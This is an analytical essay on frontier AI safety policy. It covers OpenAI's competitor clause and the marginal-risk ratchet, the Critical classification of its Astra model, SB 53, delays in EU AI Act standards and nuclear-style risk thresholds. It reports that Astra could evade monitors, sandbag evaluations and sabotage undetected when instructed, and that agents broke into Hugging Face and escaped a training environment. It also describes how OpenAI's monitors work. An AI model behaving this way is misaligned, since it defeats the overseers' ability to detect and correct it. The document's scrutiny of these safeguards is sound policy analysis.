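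*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes most of the revision harshly but approves of this clause. The reviewer does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitor, but thinks a promise to disclose publicly that it is relaxing safeguards, and to share supporting information, is better than the alternative. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, which is similar to Karnofsky's argument for Anthropic's new policy.

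OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause. Using it would require a public acknowledgement, and in its announcements about Astra in August and September 2026, the company instead claimed that its safeguards met its ordinary standard. OpenAI also does not seem to have replaced the 2025 text, although it said in August that it would.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, several of which take competitors' behaviour into account. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. Google DeepMind added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, because Google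 DeepMind did not commit to announcing a change or to remaining more careful than the least careful developer.

Meta's framework of February 2025 put the comparison with competitors in its definition of the highest risk level. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk. Read literally, a model doesn't meet this definition if a competitor's model already enables the same scenario, so the requirements for that level would never apply. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than an exception under OpenAI's clause, because Meta would have no departure from its policy to announce.

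### Fixed baselines and marginal risk

Any claim that a model adds risk needs a baseline for comparison. A marginal-risk baseline includes whatever competitors have released by the time of the decision, so it changes over time, unlike a baseline fixed at a particular date.

OpenAI's framework uses fixed baselines to decide whether a model has High capability in biology or self-improvement. In biology, the model must give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers as they worked in 2024. A competitor's new release therefore can't change whether OpenAI's model counts as High in these categories, only how strong its safeguards must be.

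Because each release can raise the baseline for the next, risk can keep rising in small steps. Suppose everyone regards a 10% increase in risk as too small to be meaningful. If the prevailing risk is 100 units, the first developer can release a model that raises it to 110. The second developer then measures from 110 and may raise it to 121. Each can truthfully report that its own model added no more than 10%.

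| Releases | Highest permitted risk, measured from the latest level | Highest permitted risk, measured from the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 110 |
| 4 | 146 | 110 |
| 8 | 214 | 110 |
| 16 | 459 | 110 |
| 24 | 985 | 110 |

After eight releases the risk has more than doubled, and after twenty-four it is nearly ten times the original, even though no developer has broken the rule. More accurate assessments wouldn't help, because every assessment in the example is already correct.

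The table shows the most risk the rule permits, and the actual risk may be lower. Developers might not use the whole allowance, and the risk can fall between releases as software companies repair flaws or governments improve their defences. If each release raised the risk by 10% and these improvements then removed 10% of the total, the risk would stay almost level (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). But the rule does nothing to ensure that defences improve this quickly.

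### The case for marginal risk

The best argument for considering marginal risk is that safeguards exist to prevent harm, and sometimes they don't prevent any. If a competitor has published the weights of a model that gives detailed help with a certain attack, nobody can recall them, and attackers will use that model whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI's refusals then mostly inconvenience students, doctors and security staff who ask similar questions for good reasons.

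Strict safeguards can increase total risk if they drive customers to a more careless developer. In a hypothetical market of 100 million tasks a year, a cautious developer's models cause one serious accident per million tasks and a careless developer's cause ten. If the cautious developer's safeguards are so slow and intrusive that it wins only 20% of the market, the total is 20 + 800 = 820 accidents. If it relaxed them and had two accidents per million, but won 60% of the market, the total would fall to 120 + 400 = 520. The change would reduce accidents as long as its share rose above 22.5%. This is another example of the theory of the second best, because once one developer drops its safeguards, it may be safer for another to relax some of its own.

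A fixed baseline also has problems. As time passes, it becomes harder to say what a novice could have done with 2021 tools, and the answer matters less to decisions about what to release today.

These are good reasons to consider marginal risk in a single decision, especially when the competitor's release is irreversible. They are weaker when the competitor offers its model only through its own servers and could still add safeguards or withdraw it. They also depend on the competitor's behaviour being fixed. If each company cites the other, both can justify relaxing safeguards that neither would have relaxed alone. A developer could limit the cumulative effect by publishing the risk its model adds to the current level and the total increase in risk since a fixed date, and setting a limit on each.

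### How Astra reached the Critical threshold

When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Critical capability was far off, and the company had not yet worked out which safeguards it would need. The 2025 reviewer pointed out that the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk could apply to any dangerous capability level, so it does not define how strong the safeguards must be.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was Critical. The company responded by tightening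 security, extending monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements.

Further tests removed most of the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

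Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the decision the same day.

### What OpenAI paused

By then OpenAI had slowed some of its work. In July, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Astra was not involved. OpenAI had not thought the test dangerous enough to need the safeguards it used for released products, but it later found through testing that they would have prevented the break-in.

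OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, straight after the break-in, the company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This included some of Astra's training. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

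Unlike Anthropic's delay in November, these pauses followed an incident, and some also followed a written threshold. OpenAI had committed to safeguards during development for Critical models, and when it suspected that a model was Critical, it stopped the work that lacked those safeguards. This is evidence that a vague requirement can still affect what a company does. But OpenAI wrote the conditions for resuming the work after the pause had begun, and judged for itself when it had met them.

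### What OpenAI accepted as sufficient

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. The company had to guard against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on Sol's 59%, but about one request in twelve still got through. Somebody who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past separate classifiers and avoid detection by OpenAI's account monitoring. OpenAI also initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

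The main evidence against unauthorised actions came from tests of the model's behaviour. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

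The 2025 reviewer had already criticised this kind of evidence. A model could evade detection by behaving well in tests and taking harmful actions only rarely, after release. The tests show that Astra is less inclined than Sol to break rules in the situations OpenAI thought of. This is useful, but it falls far short of proving that Astra is safe.

OpenAI compensated by monitoring its models. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. In OpenAI's research systems, this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. OpenAI runs a similar system for customers who use Astra with tools.

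However, the monitoring had become less reliable for Astra, the model that most needed it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI says that these results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or better concealment, though the tests with planted targets make the first explanation more likely.

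OpenAI judged that all this sufficiently minimised the risk. It may well have been right, and it published much of its evidence, including results unfavourable to the model. But nobody could compare the safeguards with a specific standard set beforehand, because there wasn't one. OpenAI left the details open until it had a model to release, so it never had to call its safeguards a fallback, whereas Anthropic had set an ambitious standard and gave it up when the time came to meet it.

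### Guidelines for training runs

On 18 August OpenAI said it would change the framework to cover training and release together and reflect what future models could do and where they would operate. Constantin reports that most of the text dated from 2023. The framework focused mainly on whether a model was safe to release, but the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a model can do damage during a test.

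Part of the replacement appeared on 28 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make the argument as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The full safety case is therefore the preferred standard, and the less rigorous documentation is the fallback until OpenAI learns how to write a full case.

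Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the process in detail. The team responsible for a run explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Then the guidelines add three checks:

- **A dissenting report.** Somebody else looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team must respond.
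- **A veto for each senior reviewer.** The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run.
- **An automatic pause.** If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time, the training stops.

The veto is stronger than the power of the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. If three reviewers worked independently and each had a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. People who work for the same company and read the same document are likely to miss the same things, so the real figure would be lower. The dissenting report helps because it shows the objections to all the reviewers.

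Under the system OpenAI described in August, the most serious alarms alerted its staff, who were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An employee who was asleep or unsure could let the run continue by accident. Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically unless someone responds. But acknowledging an alarm is easier than investigating it, so OpenAI still needs the August rule for alarms that someone has answered.

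The guidelines also make senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case, with consequences for their performance reviews, and give internal oversight bodies access to it. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it must publish its findings. These requirements are much more specific than "sufficiently minimize". But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which was still introducing the guidelines internally in September and expected to revise them within weeks.

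### The proposal for shared limits

Under a competitor clause, a company responds to a careless rival by lowering its own safeguards. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed raising the rival's safeguards instead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

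The proposal's strongest argument is that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, a view Constantin (2026) attributes to OpenAI in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. The score's precision would help to avoid the arguments over ambiguous tests that troubled Anthropic. But Pachocki, who proposed the measure, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from written reasoning (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence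 to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI also calculated its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing, but not where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. According to OpenAI's own findings, monitoring had become harder with Astra. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is too dismissive, because a shared limit is the right kind of remedy for a problem that no company can solve alone. But as the proposal stands, a company that exceeded the limit would face no penalty, and OpenAI could still respond by lowering its own safeguards under its competitor clause.

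### California's rule on changes

Since January 2026, a California law has made it harder for companies to change their frameworks quietly. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

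SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its policy. The developer needs no official's approval and can wait until after the change to publish its reasons. But critics and journalists can then examine a written justification, which they did not have when Anthropic made its insider amendment in May 2025. A company could still call such a revision immaterial, but the attorney general could dispute that.

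A competitor clause may let a developer avoid the rule altogether. If the framework already allows lower safeguards, the developer can lower them without changing the text, and so probably without owing the state a justification. The main protection against OpenAI lowering safeguards silently would then be its promise to acknowledge any adjustment. It is also unclear how far the rule applies to the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

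SB 53 limits the ratchet in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore use this exclusion for information found in a textbook, but not for information available only from a competitor's chatbot.

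## The EU AI Act: what applies when technical standards are late

Unlike California's SB 53, which makes developers follow safety policies they wrote themselves, the European Union's AI Act sets the requirements. These are so broad that companies need technical standards to apply them, and the bodies writing those standards have missed their deadlines. In July 2026, six days before the requirements for many high-risk AI systems were due to apply, a new law postponed them by 16 months. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, still had to comply with their requirements on time, but could use a voluntary code in place of standards.

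### How the Act relies on standards

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams. It can also count as high-risk if it is covered by a product law listed in Annex I, for example as a safety component of a medical device or a lift. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The system must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company whose software ranks job applicants can't tell from these words whether 90% accuracy is enough, or how to measure it.

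A harmonised standard supplies this kind of detail. The Commission, the EU's executive, requests the standard from a European standards body and reviews the result. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows the cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

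Providers don't have to use harmonised standards. They may choose another method if they show that the result meets the law. A harmonised standard is the preferred evidence of compliance, but the Act sets the required level of safety, which stays the same when the standard is missing.

### Why the standards are late

The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed that date. It issued a new request in June 2025, with a deadline of August 2026. (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the deadline as August 2025.) Nearly all the standards were late under either deadline.

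The exception is EN 18286, which covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its work in order. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it entered into force on 14 October. By early December it was unclear whether the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal, and without a citation it gives no presumption of conformity. It also does not cover how well any particular system performs.

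Standards closer to the systems themselves are further behind. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May 2026. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, reached the same stage on 28 May, more than 15 months after its due date, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. A Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, has 18 published standards and 35 in development. But the 18 include technical reports on background topics and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which do little to help a provider comply.

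Part of the delay came from how the work was set up. The Commission made its first request before the Act was final, so the committee was drafting standards for a law that was still changing. When the EU published the Act in July 2024, only nine months remained before the first deadline for the standards. The subject is also new. International standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, typically an organisation's, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. The committee also works by consensus, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content during drafting, though it can reject a finished standard.

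In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure for adopting standards. A draft normally goes to national members for comment and then to a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would skip the vote if the first stage went well and deal with any comments in the next version, a change they called "exceptional and temporary". This is a fallback within the process of writing standards. A flaw pointed out during the comment stage may stay in the published version, and companies could rely on that version until the next one. The Commission's review before citation then becomes the main protection against such flaws.

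### Substitutes for a missing standard

Under Article 41, the Commission may write common specifications, which are technical rules that do the job of a harmonised standard. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and at least one of these must be true:

- no standards body accepted the request;
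- the standards bodies missed the deadline;
- the standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal, and none expected there "within a reasonable period".

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Unlike with a harmonised standard, a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

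The missed deadlines seem to allow the Commission to adopt common specifications, although it could argue that the standards will arrive within a reasonable period. It had not adopted any by July 2026, when the postponement law listed common specifications among the things that were late. One likely reason is that the Commission has too few staff to write them. It says that about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, and writing a replacement takes far more work than commenting on somebody else's draft.

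Guidelines are easier to produce. They show companies how the Commission interprets the Act, but they are not binding and following them gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

For some systems, the Act compensates for a missing standard with an outside check. A provider of facial recognition, for instance, may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it needs an independent assessor, known as a notified body. This is sensible, because outside judgement matters more when there is no agreed test. But the requirement does not cover most of the uses in Annex III. A company selling software for hiring or credit scoring, for example, assesses itself whether or not a standard exists.

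### The Digital Omnibus

The remaining fallback was more time, which required a new law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would have tied the start of the high-risk requirements to a Commission decision that adequate compliance support existed. That support could be standards, common specifications or just guidelines. The requirements would apply 6 months after the decision for Annex III uses and 12 months after it for Annex I products. If the Commission never made the decision, they would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

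Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the link to standards and kept the final dates. Under European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 whether the standards are early, late or missing. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law took effect on 27 July 2026. The main dates are now:

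| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III |
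| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Requirements for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Under the Commission's proposal, confirming adequate support on 1 February 2027 would have made the Annex III requirements apply from 1 August, four months earlier than they now will. A two-month delay in the standards would have delayed the requirements by two months as well. The fixed date rules out an earlier start but provides certainty, because late standards no longer postpone the requirements.

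Part of the postponement is permanent, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that a system qualifies if even one unit is on the market by then. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements, while a company that starts two days later must comply. Moving the date by 16 months therefore also exempts systems first sold during those months, except those meant for public authorities, which have until 2030 to comply.

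Providers update software often, so many of these exemptions may not last long. But the rule gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes, including some that would make the system safer.

The Omnibus also imposes no specific duties on high-risk providers while they wait. An American employer with a temporary variance must protect its workers in other ways until it meets the standard. The EU could have required a similar interim measure, such as a short public description of each system and its known weaknesses. Data protection, discrimination and product safety laws still apply, but legislators passed the AI Act because they did not think those laws were enough.

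### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

No harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models either. European Parliament Research notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. The Act's duties for these models have nevertheless applied since August 2025. They are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this group. The provider must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

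Until a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Independent experts finished the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties applied. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all.

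The Code's safety chapter resembles the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each of these, the signatory must decide whether the risk is acceptable, as follows:

1. It defines measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached.
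2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this will keep them acceptable.
3. It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

Suppose a tier begins where a model helps 40% of novices to complete a dangerous laboratory task, and a new model helps 35% in testing. If the company's earlier tests underestimated its models by up to 8 percentage points, the true figure could be as high as 43%. The company should therefore treat the model as having reached the tier.

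A signatory may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. This rule has no exception for a signatory whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic signed up to it seven months before dropping a similar promise from its own policy.

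Each company defines its own tiers, which weakens the commitment. A company that wanted to proceed could try to redefine a tier, or argue that its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. But it would have to justify this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose fines, which nobody outside the company can do under a purely voluntary framework.

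The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and make it valid throughout the EU. A signatory that follows the Code is probably at little legal risk, since the Commission has judged it adequate. The Code's lack of an expiry date is a bigger weakness than its modest legal status. It remains the fallback until a standard replaces it, and nobody has started work on that standard.

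### Whether companies can comply without standards

Companies argued that they could not reasonably meet the high-risk requirements without standards, and many were relieved by the delay. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that EU banks, whose credit-scoring systems can be high-risk, welcomed the delay.

Their strongest argument is that without the standards, companies can't be sure what the law requires. If a small company pays for a year of accuracy tests and the standard then calls for different ones, it may have to pay again. If it does too little, it risks a fine. Large companies can hire lawyers to interpret phrases like "appropriate level", but a start-up often can't. Some providers would also have been unable to sell their systems legally, because they needed an independent assessment and governments were late in appointing the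 assessors.

Everyone else, though, could have complied without standards, even if doing so would have been expensive and uncertain. The Omnibus justifies the delay largely by "a significant increase in implementation costs". That is a legitimate reason, but it requires evidence about costs and about what people lose while they wait. The Commission estimated that its whole package of changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did no impact assessment because it said there were no policy options worth comparing.

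The EU had at least one alternative to delaying all the high-risk requirements, and had already used it for general-purpose models. Providers of those models had duties, and a code to guide them, for a year before the Commission could fine them. Legislators could have applied the high-risk requirements in August 2026 on the same terms, and delayed only the parts that needed an independent assessor. This would have been harder than with general-purpose models, which come from a small number of mostly rich companies under one regulator. High-risk systems come from many more providers, and authorities in 27 countries supervise most of them. But regulators, and companies that tried to comply, would have learned something during that year.

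Some critics think the delay did too little for companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay has only given the EU more time. If she is right, the same complaints will return in 2027 even if all the standards are ready.

### Whether delay rewards slow standard-writing

Other critics worry about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for. It also wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they include smaller companies and civil society. But when the group had asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission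 said it had no documents showing them.

On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the process. That seems right, because although the Commission followed the rules, they let people with undisclosed interests write documents with legal force.

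None of this shows that companies slowed the work on purpose, and ordinary explanations are enough to account for the delay. The incentive is still bad, because a company whose product would fail the requirements gains from each month of delay, and its employees may sit on the standards committee. The Commission's proposal would have strengthened that incentive, because each month's delay in the standards could have postponed the requirements by a month, up to the final date. With fixed dates, a late standard mostly hurts the companies that wanted to use it, since they must still comply, but without the presumption of conformity.

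This works only if companies believe the dates, and the EU has already moved them once. A second postponement would need another law, and the first took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose the next one by late March 2027, two months before the logging standard is due, for it to take effect before the December date. So the Commission will probably have to choose between more time and common specifications before it knows how late the standards are. Common specifications would be the better choice, because companies would get their technical rules and the requirements would still apply on time.

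## Frontier AI risk limits: capability thresholds in place of probabilities

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to define risk tiers by what their models can do. It does not require them to set risk thresholds, which are limits on the acceptable probability and size of harm. Nuclear regulators have used risk thresholds for decades. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably.

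### The US nuclear safety goals

American nuclear regulators once had the same problem. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that good design should reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum". It could not calculate that probability, so it relied on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over its work. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 1975 study provided the first method for estimating a reactor's overall risk, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two official inquiries urged the NRC to explain how safe a reactor had to be.

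The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. In words, they require that a nuclear plant add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and that the risk to society be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC measures this with two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
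- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 turns these into yearly chances of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The first figure implies that other accidents kill about one person in 2,000 each year.

The number of deaths depends partly on where people live and whether they can leave in time, so the objectives are awkward to apply to a single plant. NRC staff therefore use two working targets. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. If 100 reactors only just met the first target, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century.

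The working targets are also substitutes, but the NRC can explain how it chose them. Its staff set the release target by estimating how rare such releases had to be for a plant to meet the objective on prompt deaths. An earlier target of one "large release" in a million years had no such basis. The staff spent years trying to define "large" and found that any definition would make the target far stricter than the health objectives, so the NRC gave up the attempt in 1993.

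The NRC did not turn these numerical goals into legal limits. In 1990 it decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and it has used the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. The goals also cover only deaths. Staff pointed out that the Chernobyl accident had contaminated land on a large scale, but the commission never added a goal for land contamination, and the 1986 policy statement remains unchanged. Risk estimates may now become more important. In March 2026 the NRC added a risk-informed set of rules for commercial plants, and later that year it asked for comments on a draft guide to risk measures and their targets.

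### How engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment appeared in 1975. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes.

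Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 a year. It has two backup generators, and without them the core will overheat. The fault tree for "no backup power" has two branches:

- Each generator fails to start on one occasion in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- Both generators use the same fuel tank, and contaminated fuel would stop them both. The probability of this is 0.0006.

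Together these give a probability of about 0.001. The event tree multiplies the values along the sequence, giving a core damage frequency of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. If the containment building fails early in one in ten of these accidents, a large early release happens once in 200,000 years. Both frequencies are half the NRC's targets, but the engineers still have to add the frequencies of every other sequence that leads to the same result.

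An analyst who forgot the fuel tank would have estimated that core damage would occur once in 50,000 years. Real assessments are also sensitive to what analysts include and assume. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which share an owner and a Westinghouse design. The original calculations put an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. Critics could at least see and question the discrepancy because the plants had published their estimates.

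### Why the method is harder to apply to AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a GovAI paper, explains why risk estimates are much less reliable for AI. Engineers can test a generator hundreds of times to learn how often it fails. Severe AI accidents have been too rare to provide a comparable record, so analysts have to rely on risk models and expert judgement. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in help, but they provide more evidence about small harms than about catastrophes. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

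Attackers also adapt, unlike a hazard such as contaminated fuel. A criminal who fails to get past one safeguard will try another way, and an attack success rate that a company measured last month may be too low once attackers have shared a better method. The committee that proposed the first nuclear safety goals in 1980 named sabotage as one reason why nobody could be very confident that meltdowns were much rarer than one in 10,000 years.

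AI systems also change faster than reactors. A plant may run for decades on much the same design, but an AI company can release a new model within months and give an existing one new tools in the meantime. Users may therefore move to a new system before analysts have thoroughly studied the old one.

Finally, experts disagree about how a model's abilities would lead to harm, and their disagreements grow when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. Koessler and colleagues mention dividing a biological attack into five steps: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose one expert gives an attacker a 10% chance of success at each step and another gives 50%. Their estimates for the whole attack are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 32, a difference of more than 3,000 times. Small amounts of help also compound, so a model that raised the chance of success at every step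 by a fifth would make the whole attack about two and a half times as likely to succeed.

### The case for capability thresholds

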